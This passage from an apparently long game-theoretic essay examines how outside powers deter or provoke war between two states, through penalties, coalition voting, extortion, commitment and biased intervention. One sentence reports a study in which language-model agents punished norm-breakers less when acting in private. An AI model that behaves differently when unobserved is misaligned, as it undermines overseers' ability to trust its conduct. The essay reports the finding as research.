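T needs a much smaller penalty on B if it can find out after a war whether B had armed, and punishes B only if B had. A penalty of up to 0.05 makes B arm less and A bargain more harshly. The two effects cancel exactly, so the risk of war stays at 12.5%. Above 0.05, B no longer gains from arming, so it stays unarmed and accepts A's demand of 0.82. Peace is then certain, but B gets 0.18, less than the 0.23 it averaged when T did nothing.

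## Whether the third party would carry out its threat

Nearly every result so far depends on A and B believing that T will act. The case for deterrence usually assumes that the penalty is certain.

By the time T has to decide, its threat has already failed and the war has begun. Punishing now costs T an amount q, and T will pay it only if

spillover cost saved + reputation gained > q.

Spillover costs give T a reason to carry out its threat only if punishing can still prevent some of them. In the earlier embargo example, a war costs T 0.2 and the embargo costs it another 0.05. If the embargo ended the war a third sooner, and the harm to T built up evenly over time, T would save about 0.067 and would impose it. But if half of the harm came before the embargo had any effect, T would save only 0.033, and would impose the embargo only if the benefit to its reputation made up the remaining 0.017.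 If a war would ruin T in its first week, T would therefore have almost no reason to carry out its threat, even though it had an excellent reason to make it.

If a penalty doesn't shorten the war, T saves nothing by imposing it, so A will believe the threat only if it thinks T cares about its reputation. Trials of commanders after the war have this problem. A freeze on a ruling family's bank accounts may avoid it, because T can promise to lift the freeze when the fighting stops, which gives the family a reason to stop sooner.

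This creates a difficult choice for T, because A can avoid all but the postwar penalties by fighting a quick campaign, and those are the ones it has least reason to believe T would impose. A threat of military force is more credible if the force would end the war quickly. But force usually ends a war quickly by helping one side win, which in Cetinyan's account mostly changes the terms of peace.

### A reputation for punishing

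T may punish at a loss today so that others believe it next time. Suppose a dispute like the one in the penalty model arises every year, and nobody will believe T again after it fails to punish. T loses about 0.03 per dispute when the two sides believe its threat and 0.075 when they don't. Keeping its reputation therefore reduces T's loss by about 0.044 in each future dispute, while imposing the embargo loses it 0.05 now. T will punish as long as it values each year's dispute at least 53% as much as the previous year's.

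The weight could be lower than that because T is impatient or because there may not be another dispute. If T thinks each dispute has an even chance of being the last, it won't punish. Doubling the cost of the embargo raises the required weight to 73%, because T has more to lose by punishing and gains less from being able to threaten. If everyone knows which dispute is the last, T has no reputation to protect in that one, so it won't punish. It then has no reputation to protect in the dispute before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dispute.

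People who punish may also be trusted more in other dealings. In one experiment, people gave more money to those who had paid to punish someone else's bad behaviour. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) repeated the experiment with agents run by language models, and punishment fell by 16% when the agents acted in private. The agents behaved much like people only after personalities and prompts were added, so this is weak evidence about artificial agents in general.

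### When several outsiders could act

A war often harms several outsiders, and each may hope that another will do the punishing. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game with this structure, in which one volunteer is enough to provide something everyone wants, and everyone loses if nobody volunteers. Diekmann (1993) gives the example of a group facing someone who has broken a norm.

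Suppose that n outsiders each gain b if at least one of them punishes, and that punishing costs q, which is less than b. They decide at the same time. An outsider that acts gets b − q. One that holds back gets b unless all the others hold back too. If each holds back with probability h, the two choices are equally good when

b − q = b × (1 − hⁿ⁻¹),

which means that hⁿ⁻¹ = q/b. The chance that all n hold back is hⁿ, so

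chance that nobody acts = (q/b)^(n/(n−1)).

In the table, q is half of b. The last column applies the result to the penalty model, with penalties that total 0.2 if anyone acts.

| Number of outsiders | Chance that each holds back | Chance that nobody acts | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 19% |
| 5 | 84% | 42% | 23% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% | 24% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 50% | 25% |

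A lone outsider always punishes, because it can't leave the job to anyone else. Each additional outsider makes the others less likely to act, enough to lower the chance that anyone punishes at all, even though there is one more possible punisher. On average each outsider gets b − q, the same as it would get by punishing.

*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) shows that larger groups are still more likely to do nothing even when only one of the volunteers has to act. Sharing the work can do more to prevent inaction. If each additional punisher halves the burden on each of them, the chance that nobody acts drops to 11% for two outsiders and 20% for five. Navies that each patrol a stretch of the same coast might reduce the burden this much. If sharing reduces it even more, a bigger group can be more likely to act than a small one.

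Some penalties work only if every outsider takes part. An embargo may fail if one large trader keeps selling, so no outsider can leave the work to the rest. But each will join only if it expects all the others to join. With five outsiders and the same costs, each has to think every one of the others is at least 84% likely to join.

The game also has n equilibria, in each of which one outsider acts and the others don't. Diekmann notes that groups usually can't reach these without coordination. A treaty can coordinate the outsiders by naming a guarantor, although the guarantor may still wait if it suspects that someone else will step in.

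The outsiders could also agree in advance to pay a forfeit if they fail to act. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies such contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The contracts make cooperation an equilibrium, and with two players it is the only one. With three players, another equilibrium can survive. In the paper's example, two players who both betray the third pay their forfeits to each other, so equal forfeits cancel out.

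### Joint threats

A powerful state can make its threats stronger by combining them. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2023) models a *hegemon*, a state that can coordinate punishments across many economic relationships, including some that belong to other countries' firms and governments. The model concerns broken contracts and political demands, but a hegemon could use the same power against a state that starts a war.

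Suppose A would gain 0.10 by defaulting on a loan from T and would lose future credit worth 0.06. A would default, so T doesn't lend. A could also gain 0.02 by not paying for goods imported from T, but would lose trade worth 0.08, so T can safely sell to A. If T threatens to end both relationships after either breach, A can gain at most 0.12 by cheating and would lose 0.14, so T can also make the loan. The joint threat works because A's net loss from cheating on the trade, 0.06, is larger than its net gain from defaulting on the loan, 0.04.

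As Clayton and colleagues point out, a joint threat adds nothing if A can easily buy the same goods elsewhere, or if both relationships were already secure. It can also cover too many breaches to deter them all. If A would gain 0.1 by attacking B, T can't prevent the attack just by adding it to the list of breaches, because A could attack, default and keep the goods all at once, gaining 0.22 and losing 0.14.

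Clayton and colleagues model the threats as *trigger strategies*, in which one breach ends a relationship permanently. This is plausible for a lender that expects a defaulter to default again, because it loses nothing by refusing another loan. But a state that attacks its neighbour may still be a profitable trading partner. If so, T would lose that trade by punishing it, so the joint threat raises q as well as the penalty.

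A hegemon can address the volunteer's dilemma by pressuring other outsiders to join in. The paper applies its model to the American demand that European governments and firms stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In the model they comply because they value other things the United States provides, such as access to dollar payments and shared intelligence. As more of them stop, the equipment becomes less useful to everyone else, including firms that the United States can't pressure.

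A hegemon can also use the same power for purposes unrelated to peace, such as charging more for its goods and loans or insisting on political concessions. Clayton and colleagues find that these demands can make the world as a whole worse off. A rival hegemon limits such demands. If two hegemons control exactly the same relationships, neither can extract any payment, because the target can turn to the other. For the same reason, a state planning a war has less to fear from a hegemon if a rival will provide the same credit and goods.

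### Deciding by vote

A coalition can vote on whether to punish and, if it decides to, require every member to share the burden. A member then can't leave the punishing to others. If five members split the burden in the example above, each bears a tenth of b and gains b, so each should vote to punish.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026) examines how voting affects a threat. The coalition in the model owns its weapons jointly. No coalition of states owns nuclear weapons this way today. Everyone knows the voting rule in advance. Each member votes to retaliate with one probability after a real attack and another after a false alarm, which may be an accident or an attack that the coalition blames on the wrong state. The members are also the potential victims, but outsiders voting on whether to punish someone else's war would face similar odds.

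If R is the chance of retaliation after a real attack, an attacker expects (1 − R) × gain − R × penalty. It therefore attacks when

R < gain / (gain + penalty).

In one case Aambø considers, four members have equal votes, and none is fully resolute or fully informed. Each votes to retaliate 60% of the time after a real attack and 20% of the time after a false alarm.

| Votes needed | Retaliation after an attack | Retaliation after a false alarm | An attack pays if the gain exceeds |
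|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 59% | 38 times the penalty |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 4.6 times the penalty |
| 3 | 48% | 3% | 0.9 times the penalty |
| 4 | 13% | 0.2% | 0.15 times the penalty |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost rules out mistaken retaliation, but it would leave an attacker with little to fear. Even if each of the four members were 85% likely to vote for retaliation after a real attack, all four would agree only about half the time. An attacker can also prevent retaliation by winning over a single member.

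Aambø compares seven ways of distributing the votes under 14 sets of probabilities. Equal votes did best on average, and giving one member all the votes did worst. Unequal votes did better when they favoured the members who judged attacks most accurately, and worse when they favoured less accurate members. The best threshold was usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls majority rule although it is only half. This rule produced retaliation after 92% of attacks and 12% of false alarms, excluding one case in which members were barely better than guessing.

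Aambø scores each rule by subtracting its rate of mistaken retaliation from its rate of correct retaliation, which ignores how often each situation arises. Suppose there are ten false alarms for every real attack. At the rates in the table, requiring two votes then leads to 0.8 correct retaliations and 1.8 mistaken ones per real attack, while requiring three leads to 0.5 correct and about 0.3 mistaken. A coalition with nuclear weapons would surely prefer the higher threshold. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects punishment even if it keeps the peace has less to lose by attacking. The attack condition leaves out this effect.

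Aambø also assumes that members vote independently, but admits that this is highly unlikely. If all four relied on the same intelligence and always voted alike, they would retaliate after 60% of attacks and 20% of false alarms, no matter how many votes were required.

### Extortion by those who can trigger the punishment

When outsiders rely on one side to tell them what happened, that side can use its reports against the other. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) shows that this can destroy the cooperation the punishment is meant to protect.

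In one model, a long-lived employer deals with workers one at a time. Each worker decides how hard to work, and the employer decides what to pay. Later workers don't see the effort or the pay, but each worker can send them a message. If workers are honest, the employer pays those who work hard, because otherwise they would report her and later workers would refuse to work for her.

But a worker can do no work and still threaten to report the employer unless she pays him slightly less than the usual wage. A false report would hurt her as much as an honest one, so she pays. Every worker can see this, so nobody works. The employer then has no future cooperation to lose, so a report can no longer hurt her. Barron and Guo prove that in every equilibrium of this game, nobody works and nobody is paid.

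Airbnb has had a version of this problem. Some hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute, then discouraged refund requests by writing scathing reviews of guests who complained.

Something similar could happen on a border between A and B, where A pays B to stop its militias from raiding. Restraining them costs B 0.1. If A stops paying, B will complain to outsiders, whose sanctions would cost A 0.2. B can therefore let the militias raid, saving the 0.1, and still collect nearly 0.2 from A by threatening to complain.

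Barron and Guo define an accuser's *leverage* as the harshest punishment it can trigger. Here B's leverage is 0.2 whether or not it restrains the militias, so B has no reason to restrain them. All the remedies work by giving more leverage to accusers who have behaved well.

Outsiders can do this by investigating the accuser's conduct. Suppose they impose sanctions only if inspectors report that B restrained its militias, and the inspectors are right 80% of the time. B's complaint then exposes A to an expected loss of 0.16 if B showed restraint and 0.04 if it didn't. Restraint brings B an extra 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 it costs, so B restrains its militias. If the inspectors were right only 70% of the time, restraint would bring in just 0.08, and B would let the militias raid. Investigating whether A *paid* usually doesn't help, because it doesn't reveal whether B had earned the money.

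A continuing relationship between the two sides can also discourage extortion. They can agree to stay on good terms when A refuses to pay for a border that B didn't keep quiet, and to let relations sour if A gives in, which gives A a reason to refuse. Barron and Guo find that, with enough patience, a relationship can support effort that lowers the agent's payoff by up to three times the difference between good and bad relations. If that difference is 0.04 to each side, B would accept restraint that lowers its payoff by up to 0.12. A weak relationship gives little protection against extortion. At a General Motors plant in California in the 1980s, workers used the threat of grievances to get away with absenteeism, and the plant eventually closed.

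Outsiders can also threaten a milder punishment. When only some agents are willing to go to the trouble of extortion, the best punishment for the employer is usually milder than it would be otherwise, because a harsher one gives agents more leverage and tempts more of them to try. In the penalty model, larger penalties always made war rarer, but A and B could not trigger them falsely.

An extortion threat may also not be credible, since B gains nothing by complaining once A has refused to pay. Barron and Guo (2019), in an earlier draft under the same title, acknowledge that without some form of commitment there is always an equilibrium in which agents don't carry out their threats. But they argue that there are also equilibria in which agents are willing to carry them out, because they lose nothing by sending the message. An accuser that strictly prefers to tell the truth wouldn't extort.

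### Agents that can bind themselves

T wouldn't have to worry about q if it could bind itself before the war. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024) gives a small example of how commitment helps. An informed player wants another player to act in a certain way in the first of two rounds, and threatens to withhold useful information in the second if the other player doesn't. By the second round, both would gain from sharing the information, so the threat isn't believable unless the informed player can commit to it at the start.

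Governments can partly bind themselves, for example with laws that impose sanctions automatically, but they can repeal those laws. Advanced AI systems might be able to bind themselves more firmly. Clifton suggests that they could let others inspect copies of them to check what they have committed to, or could build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

In the penalty model, war is half as likely when T is certain to punish it as when there is only an even chance that T will. T punishes in 12.5% of disputes in both cases, so the greater certainty prevents wars without making punishment more frequent.

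Extortion is different because the threatener can demand more as its threats become more believable. Suppose the target's loss from the threatened harm is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the target knows that value. The target expects the threatener to carry out the threat with probability t, so it pays if t times the loss is more than the demand. If the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, its most profitable demand is t/2, which half of all targets refuse regardless of t. The threatener then carries out the threat in 10% of all cases when t is 0.2, and in 50% when t is 1.

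Clifton warns that more credible commitments could embolden agents to make more threats and so increase the total losses from conflict. The warning is partly based on unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Clifton works, but the example shows that this can happen. A third party that asks only for peace can be trusted fairly safely with the power to bind itself, but if it can also dictate the terms of the peace, it has much the same incentives as an extortionist.

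Third parties that can bind themselves can also make incompatible commitments. T might commit to punishing B unless B lets A have 0.6 of the valley, while a rival commits to punishing A if it takes more than 0.4. At least one of them must then impose a penalty however the valley is divided, and neither can back down.

Clifton mentions several ways to reduce this danger. Agents could agree to hold another round of bargaining to resolve any conflict between their commitments. An AI could also have a *surrogate goal*, meaning it would respond to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as if they were threats to what its overseers value. A threatener could then make the harmless threat instead, and carrying it out would do little damage.

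*Boomerang* proposes a compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base that choice on what others have already decided. The delay prevents some collisions between commitments if everyone adopts it. But an agent that could commit immediately, outside the protocol, might gain by doing so and leaving the others to adjust.

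### What agents gain by showing their plans

An agent that can prove what it intends may not need to bind itself further. If T could show A that it was willing to punish, A wouldn't have to guess. Third parties that stayed silent would then look less willing, so the most willing of them would reveal themselves too, and the same would happen among those that remained. Economists call this *unraveling*. T would lose the ability to bluff, but a pivot could still keep two rivals uncertain about what it would do. An artificial agent could make sure that both rivals agreed on the odds by letting them read a program that makes the choice at random.

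Unraveling can fail when the proof would reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. The country keeps them out, and there is a war if it is strong.

Suppose, for illustration, that B would win a war 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, and that A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong. War would cost each side 0.1. A does best to demand 0.8 of the valley. A weak B would accept, but a strong B would fight. If a strong B proved its strength, the two could agree to give A 0.3 of the valley, which would leave each 0.1 better off than a war. But if A could then use the weak point to do B 0.15 of damage, B would prefer to fight.

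DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side choose a program that can read the other side's program before revealing anything. B's program discloses B's strength and weak point only if A's program will keep to the agreed division and won't exploit the information. Otherwise, B's program reveals nothing to A and punishes A. The two sides don't need a mediator to hold the secrets or enforce the deal.

They prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. That includes every such outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another, so private information no longer makes war unavoidable.

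The programs could get stuck if each waited for the other's decision. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, which leaves a player able to gain a little by cheating. If that probability is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff.

The players also have to be sure that the programs they read are the ones that will run, and that reading them won't expose the secrets too early. One suggestion is to put copies of the agents in a sealed environment where they can inspect each other and send out only what the programs allow. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that current AI systems couldn't do these things, and Clifton adds that early advanced systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do them.

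Even with these abilities, the players have to settle on the same deal. The theorem allows many outcomes, from an even split to one in which a player gets barely more than it would under punishment. If their programs require different deals, each will treat the other as cheating and punish it.

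## How the third party's own preferences change the result

A third party that is sure to act may have goals other than peace. Amegashie (2009), in *Third-Party Intervention in Conflicts and the Indirect Samaritan’s Dilemma*, cites a count of 213 interventions in civil conflicts between 1918 and 1994, of which 140 clearly favoured one side. Does a threat still prevent war when T would rather see its ally win, keep a rival weak or end up on the winning side?

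### Paying for peace or for victory

Chang, Potter and Sanders (2007) model a third party that already has an ally and must decide how much to help it. They find that its help can make peace, break it or do neither. A simple contest over the river valley, with invented rules and numbers, shows how each of these can happen:

1. T promises to pay a share of its ally's bill for arms.
2. B, which holds the valley, buys arms.
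3. A sees what B has bought, and then either buys arms and attacks or gives up.

The valley is worth 1 to each side, a unit of arms costs 1, and a side's chance of winning is its share of all the arms. Without T, each side buys 0.25 units and wins half the time.

A gives up only if B has at least 1 unit of weapons. If B has less, A's first few weapons would still bring it more than they cost. B will buy 1 unit only if T pays half the bill, so T must spend 0.5 to get peace. If T pays a third of the bill, it spends 0.19 and B's chance of winning rises to 75%, but there is still a war.

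Suppose T is B's ally and gains 1 if B keeps the valley. The cheaper policy leaves T with 0.75 − 0.19 = 0.56 on average, before spillovers, while peace leaves it with 0.5. T therefore prefers to help B fight, unless it would lose more than 0.06 from the war's spillovers. A neutral T would gain from peace only by avoiding the spillovers, so it would pay for the arms that prevent war only if its losses from spillovers would exceed 0.5. Here bias makes T more willing to pay for those arms, because they also secure the valley for its ally.

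Bias has the opposite effect if T's ally is A. Suppose the valley is worth 2 to B and 1 to A. Without T's help, B buys 1 unit and A gives up. If T offers to pay a tenth of A's bill, B buys 0.9 units, A buys 0.1, and they fight. T spends 0.01, and A gets a one-in-ten chance of winning the valley. B could still have deterred A by buying 1.11 units, but it does slightly better by buying less and risking a fight.

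Deterring an attack can cost T far more than backing one, because T has to make even A's first weapon a bad investment to deter A, but only has to make that weapon slightly worthwhile to break the peace. However, the two sides in this contest can't compromise, and a deal might cost everyone less than either policy.

### When T doesn't know how strong the enemy is

The enemy of T's ally may also change its behaviour because it expects T to help. Amegashie's model has two rounds of fighting between T's ally, B, and B's enemy, A. In each round B arms first and A responds. T can help B only in the second round, perhaps because its legislature is slow to approve the money. T doesn't know how strong A is, and its help does less good against a strong enemy, so it will send less if A looks strong.

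A weak A can exploit this by buying more arms in the first round than it otherwise would. If A loses 0.02 by buying the extra arms but would have lost 0.05 from the aid they discourage, it gains by bluffing. B knows A is bluffing but can't prove it to T. The promise of help has made the first round of fighting worse, even though B has done nothing reckless.

T can remove the reason to bluff by fixing its aid in advance, regardless of how the first round goes. This isn't always better, because if a strong A and a weak A behave differently in the first round, T would lose useful information about how much to send. In the model, fighting may also intensify before an intervention that everyone expects and then ease afterwards, which suggests that some interventions look more successful than they are.

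In Grillo and Nicolò (2022), in *Learning it the hard way*, nobody knows how strong the attacker is, including the attacker. T's payoff doesn't depend on who owns the disputed land. T fears that victory will make the attacker more confident and so more aggressive later. The main steps are:

1. T publicly limits how much military aid it will send to B.
2. A attacks or keeps the peace.
3. If A attacks, B surrenders or fights.
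4. If they fight, everyone learns something about A's strength from the result.

If fighting would harm the attacker enough, the third party promises the defender enough aid to deter the attack. Otherwise, no promise will prevent the attack, and the third party has to decide whether it wants the defender to fight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong A would win 80% of the time and a weak A 40%. At first, A thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak. T's loss is the square of the probability A assigns to being strong, so a very confident A is much worse for T than a moderately confident one. If B surrenders, A learns nothing and T loses 0.25. If B fights, A's confidence that it is strong rises to 67% after a victory and falls to 25% after a defeat. A's average confidence is still 50%, but T's average loss is now 0.29. T would therefore rather let B surrender. Grillo and Nicolò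 compare this with the Munich agreement of 1938.

If B will fight anyway, T can't avoid the gamble, so it sends aid. But if A wins despite the aid, A has more reason to think itself strong, which is bad for T. In the example, suppose each percentage point of aid lowers A's chance of winning by one point, whether A is strong or weak. T then does best to send just enough to make the battle even. Suppose also that B surrenders if its chance of winning without aid is below 25%.

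| Chance that A is strong | A's chance of winning without aid | Aid that T sends | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | None | Fights |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | Fights |
| 75% | 70% | 20 points | Fights |
| 90% | 76% | None | Surrenders |

Aid rises with A's expected strength until B is no longer willing to fight alone, and then it drops to zero. Grillo and Nicolò think this may explain why other countries did so little about some attacks on weak states, such as Georgia in 2008. B can also pressure T into sending aid by stirring up patriotism at home. If this makes B willing to fight with a 24% chance of winning, T will send it 26 points of aid.

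The limit on aid matters because A can't see how much T sends. T would always be tempted to send more in secret, so A would assume that it had beaten the largest possible amount. A public limit prevents A from reading too much into a victory. Grillo and Nicolò give the example of President Biden's statement in March 2022 that the United States would not fight Russia in Ukraine. T also increases economic sanctions along with aid, hoping that the sanctions will bring a more peaceful government to power in A.

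But a small change in T's preferences could reverse the case for letting B surrender. In the last row of the table, using aid to make B fight would raise T's average loss by only about 0.005. If T also lost 0.02 whenever A took the valley, it would rather pay for B's defence, as long as the spillovers from the war were small.

### Joining the side that will win

Some third parties haven't chosen a side when a war begins. Powell (2017) studies one in a *war of attrition*, where two sides fight until one gives up and neither knows how long the other can last. The third party cares which side wins, but if it takes sides, it also wants to back the winner.

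T's wish for A to win can conflict with its wish to be on the winning side. Suppose a victory for A is worth 0.2 more to T than a victory for B, and being on the winning side is worth 0.3. If T's help changed nothing, T would simply join whichever side was more likely to win. If T's help raised its chosen side's chance of winning by 20 points, T would also gain 0.04 from joining A instead of abandoning it, so it would accept a somewhat lower chance of being on the winning side in order to help A.

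Powell also finds that the expectation that T will help A can drive T towards B. This "boomerang" effect (unrelated to the protocol of that name) makes it hard to predict whom T will join.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that B is tough and will fight for years. Otherwise it is soft and may quit early. T will decide in the spring whether to join A, and will join only if it thinks the chance that B is tough is below 70%.

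- If B expects T to join A, five in six soft Bs quit before the spring. A B that is still fighting is then 80% likely to be tough, so T joins B.
- If B expects T to join B, only half of the soft ones quit. A B that is still fighting is then 57% likely to be tough, so T joins A.

Whatever B confidently expects T to do turns out to be wrong, so T's choice has to be uncertain. This is bad for deterrence, because a threat can't restrain a government if the outsider making it might become its ally.

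### How bias can make a promise believable

A promise of support that costs nothing to make usually carries little weight. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, finds an exception when the promise makes T's ally bolder. An ally that trusts an empty promise may start a war and lose it, which T would regret if it cares about the ally. In the model, T backs A:

1. T says whether it will support A.
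2. A demands a share of the valley from B.
3. If B refuses, A fights or leaves things as they are.
4. If A fights, T joins it or stays out.

T and A want the same thing from the dispute, but only T knows whether it would find a war too costly to join. As an invented example, suppose A holds half the valley and would win a war 10% of the time alone and 70% of the time with T. Fighting costs A 0.05. It costs B either 0.05, with 60% probability, or 0.25.

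If T promises support and A believes it, A demands 0.95 of the valley. B accepts if its costs are high and fights if they are low. A T that wouldn't help but promises to anyway gets 0.95 the four times in ten that B accepts. The other six times, A fights alone and can expect only 0.1. Lying therefore gives T an average of 0.44, less than the 0.5 it gets by staying silent. A T that would help, and would lose 0.1 by joining the war, averages 0.74 if it promises support. So only a sincere T makes the promise, and both A and B can believe it.

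The promise works because it raises the risk of war, here from zero to 60%. Trager shows that if believing T would make war less likely, the others would learn nothing from what T says. An outsider that wants only peace has this problem when it threatens both sides, since every outsider would like to be believed. It has to rely on something other than its words, such as its reputation.

The promise also fails if T is too strong. If T's help made A almost certain to win, even a B with low costs would give in, so a lie would carry no risk. T's interests must also be close enough to A's. Trager contrasts Czechoslovakia in 1938 with Belgium. Britain would not have wanted the Czechs to fight alone for the Sudetenland, so a British promise to support them could have given Germany some information. A promise to Belgium would have been less informative, because Britain might have wanted Belgium to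 resist an invasion even without British help, to make it harder for the invader to reach Britain.

T also cannot use this method to convince the others that it will defend A only if A keeps to the existing division and B attacks. Such a promise would be the most useful one for a power trying to restrain both sides.

Favretto (2009), in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, argues that a powerful intervener is more likely to bring about peace when it strongly favours one side, or has no bias, than when its bias is weak. When it strongly favours one side, a settlement is likely because both sides are sure that it will use force to uphold the agreement. When its bias is weaker, talks tend to fail because they doubt that it will use force. An intervener with no bias makes peace more likely because it acts as a mediator and looks for terms that both sides can accept.

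The first half of this follows from what T stands to lose. Suppose T loses 0.15 by enforcing an agreement, and without enforcement the side T favors would lose 0.4 of the valley. If T values the valley at 0.5, not enforcing would lose it 0.2, so it enforces. If T values the valley at 0.3, not enforcing would lose it only 0.12, so it doesn't. A and B may not know exactly how much T cares, but they have little doubt when T is obviously partisan.

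Favretto supports the argument with American and British interventions in the Balkans. A few cases from one region can show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. A settlement that a strong partisan enforces is also likely to favour the side it supports.

### Hiding resolve to keep outside support

The third party may favour whichever side seems less eager to fight. This gives a government a reason to look harmless even when its enemy needs to know that it is willing to fight. Wolford (2020), in *War and diplomacy on the world stage*, models a government that knows whether it is willing to fight, an enemy that doesn't know, and a third party that will oppose the government unless it shows restraint. That opposition would add to the government's losses in a war.

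An invented example shows why the size of the added cost matters. A demands 0.6 of the valley and is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to fight for that share. A first chooses whether to mobilise its army. Mobilising makes T oppose A and raises A's cost of war by k, but commits A to fight if B refuses. If A doesn't mobilise, T doesn't oppose it, and A can still choose to fight or settle for 0.3 if B refuses.

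War is worth 0.4 to a willing A and 0.05 to an unwilling one, before T's opposition. Half of all Bs would fight any A. The other half would give in to a mobilised A that they thought willing, but would refuse a quiet A because it might be bluffing. Every B therefore refuses a quiet A, which leaves a willing A with 0.4 and an unwilling one with 0.3.

| Cost added by T (k) | Unwilling A's result if it mobilises | Willing A's result if it mobilises | What happens |
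|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.325 | 0.50 | An unwilling A is tempted to bluff |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.45 | Only a willing A mobilises, and it fights half the time |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | Nobody mobilises, and a willing A always fights |

The figures for mobilising rest on the assumption that B takes it as proof that A is willing to fight. If T doesn't oppose mobilising, B can't keep relying on that proof, because A would gain by mobilising even when it is unwilling to fight. A modest threat of opposition from T stops this bluffing, so B can tell whether A is willing to fight. A larger threat stops A from mobilising even when it is willing to fight, because it wants to keep T on its side. B then mistakenly refuses A's terms, and the risk of war doubles from 25% to 50%.

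Wolford reaches the same two conclusions about modest and large threats. In Wolford's model, war is also more likely when third parties think the government is generally restrained, presumably because such a government can keep their support by doing nothing to contradict that reputation.

The earlier result that a larger penalty always makes war rarer assumes that A and B face the penalty whenever they fight. Here, A can escape it by looking peaceful, so a larger penalty gives A more reason to hide its intentions.

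Coalition partners can have a similar effect. The Strauss Center's *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (2014) summarises an earlier article in which Wolford argues that partners often demand limits on a military operation, which makes a coalition's threat look weaker. This can make war more or less likely, depending on how strong the target is.

### When no settlement satisfies all three

So far, there has usually been a deal that A and B both preferred to war, and T's preferences affected whether they found it. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that if T has its own goal and can fight for it, there may be no such deal. This can happen even if all three have full information and every promise is binding.

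In Gallop's model, three states disagree about a single policy, such as how much of a river's water farmers may divert. The policy can be anything from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and each state loses more the further it is from its ideal. The game has three steps:

1. Chance proposes a policy, following a rule that favours peace whenever any policy could achieve it.
2. Each state accepts the policy or attacks another state.
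3. If only two are fighting, the third joins them or stays out.

The winner of a war sets the policy for all three. Suppose B wants 0, T wants 0.2 and A wants 1. They are equally strong, and each loses 0.1 by fighting.

If the third state never joins, no policy is acceptable to both A and B. B can attack T and win half the time, which gives an average policy of 0.1. Including the losses from fighting, B loses 0.2, so it will accept no policy above 0.2. A can also attack T, which gives an average policy of 0.6. That is 0.4 away from A's ideal, and A loses another 0.1 by fighting, so it will accept nothing below 0.5.

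Without T, this problem would disappear, because A and B would each win half their wars against the other and both would prefer any policy between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. T gives each of them a second opponent, and both would do better to attack T than each other. B loses little even if T wins, because T wants nearly the same policy. A would rather replace T's policy than risk ending up with B's.

T can also restore peace, because an attacker has to consider whether the remaining state will join in. The table adds that state's choice and changes only the costs of fighting.

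| Cost of fighting for B, T and A | B accepts up to | A accepts down to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Peace, because any attack would draw in all three |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.18 | War between two states, with the third staying out |
| 0.04, 0.20, 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.46 | War, which spreads to all three if B attacks T |

In the first row, anyone who attacks one opponent must also face the other, which makes a compromise attractive. In the second row, A would lose too much by joining the war when B attacks T, so B isn't afraid to attack. In the last row, A would join, but that danger isn't quite enough to make B accept a policy that A also accepts.

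Gallop describes Taiwan as a case like the one in the first row. China would prefer attacking Taiwan alone to any policy that Taiwan and the United States would accept, but it expects the United States to join the war, so it tolerates a compromise. Trager instead emphasises the danger that open American support for full independence would embolden Taiwan and might provoke a Chinese attack. The two accounts are compatible if American support is firm enough to deter an attack but doesn't extend to changing Taiwan's status.

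In Gallop's view, Pakistan had no such compromise because two outsiders were punishing it for opposite choices. The Pakistani Taliban carried out bombings when Pakistan cooperated with the United States against militants, and the United States carried out more drone strikes when Pakistan refused.

The result depends on what the states are fighting over. Gallop finds that if three states divide up land and each cares only about its own share, there is always a division that all of them prefer to war. A policy is harder to agree on because the same one applies to all three. The result also depends on the assumption that the winner of a two-state war sets the policy for all three. In the example, B can overrule A by beating T, although A's army hasn't fought. This seems plausible if T controls the dam, but not if A can dig its own canal.

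Gallop also notes that about 15% of militarised disputes with more than two participants become wars, compared with about 2% of disputes between two states. This fits the theory, but serious disputes may also attract more participants. Formal alliances don't change Gallop's results much unless fighting together makes the allies much stronger. If it does, wars are rarer but involve more states.

### Third parties on opposite sides

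When one outsider backs A and another backs B, whether their efforts cancel out depends on what each threatens or promises. The next table uses the model of a single demand and assumes that the two outsiders' efforts are always equal in size.

| What each outsider will do if A and B fight | Chance of war | A's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 0.65 |
| Penalise the other's ally by 0.1 | 12.5% | 0.65 |
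| Send its own ally troops that raise its chance of winning by 0.2 | 37.5% | 0.65 |
| Reduce its own ally's losses by 0.1 | 62.5% | 0.65 |

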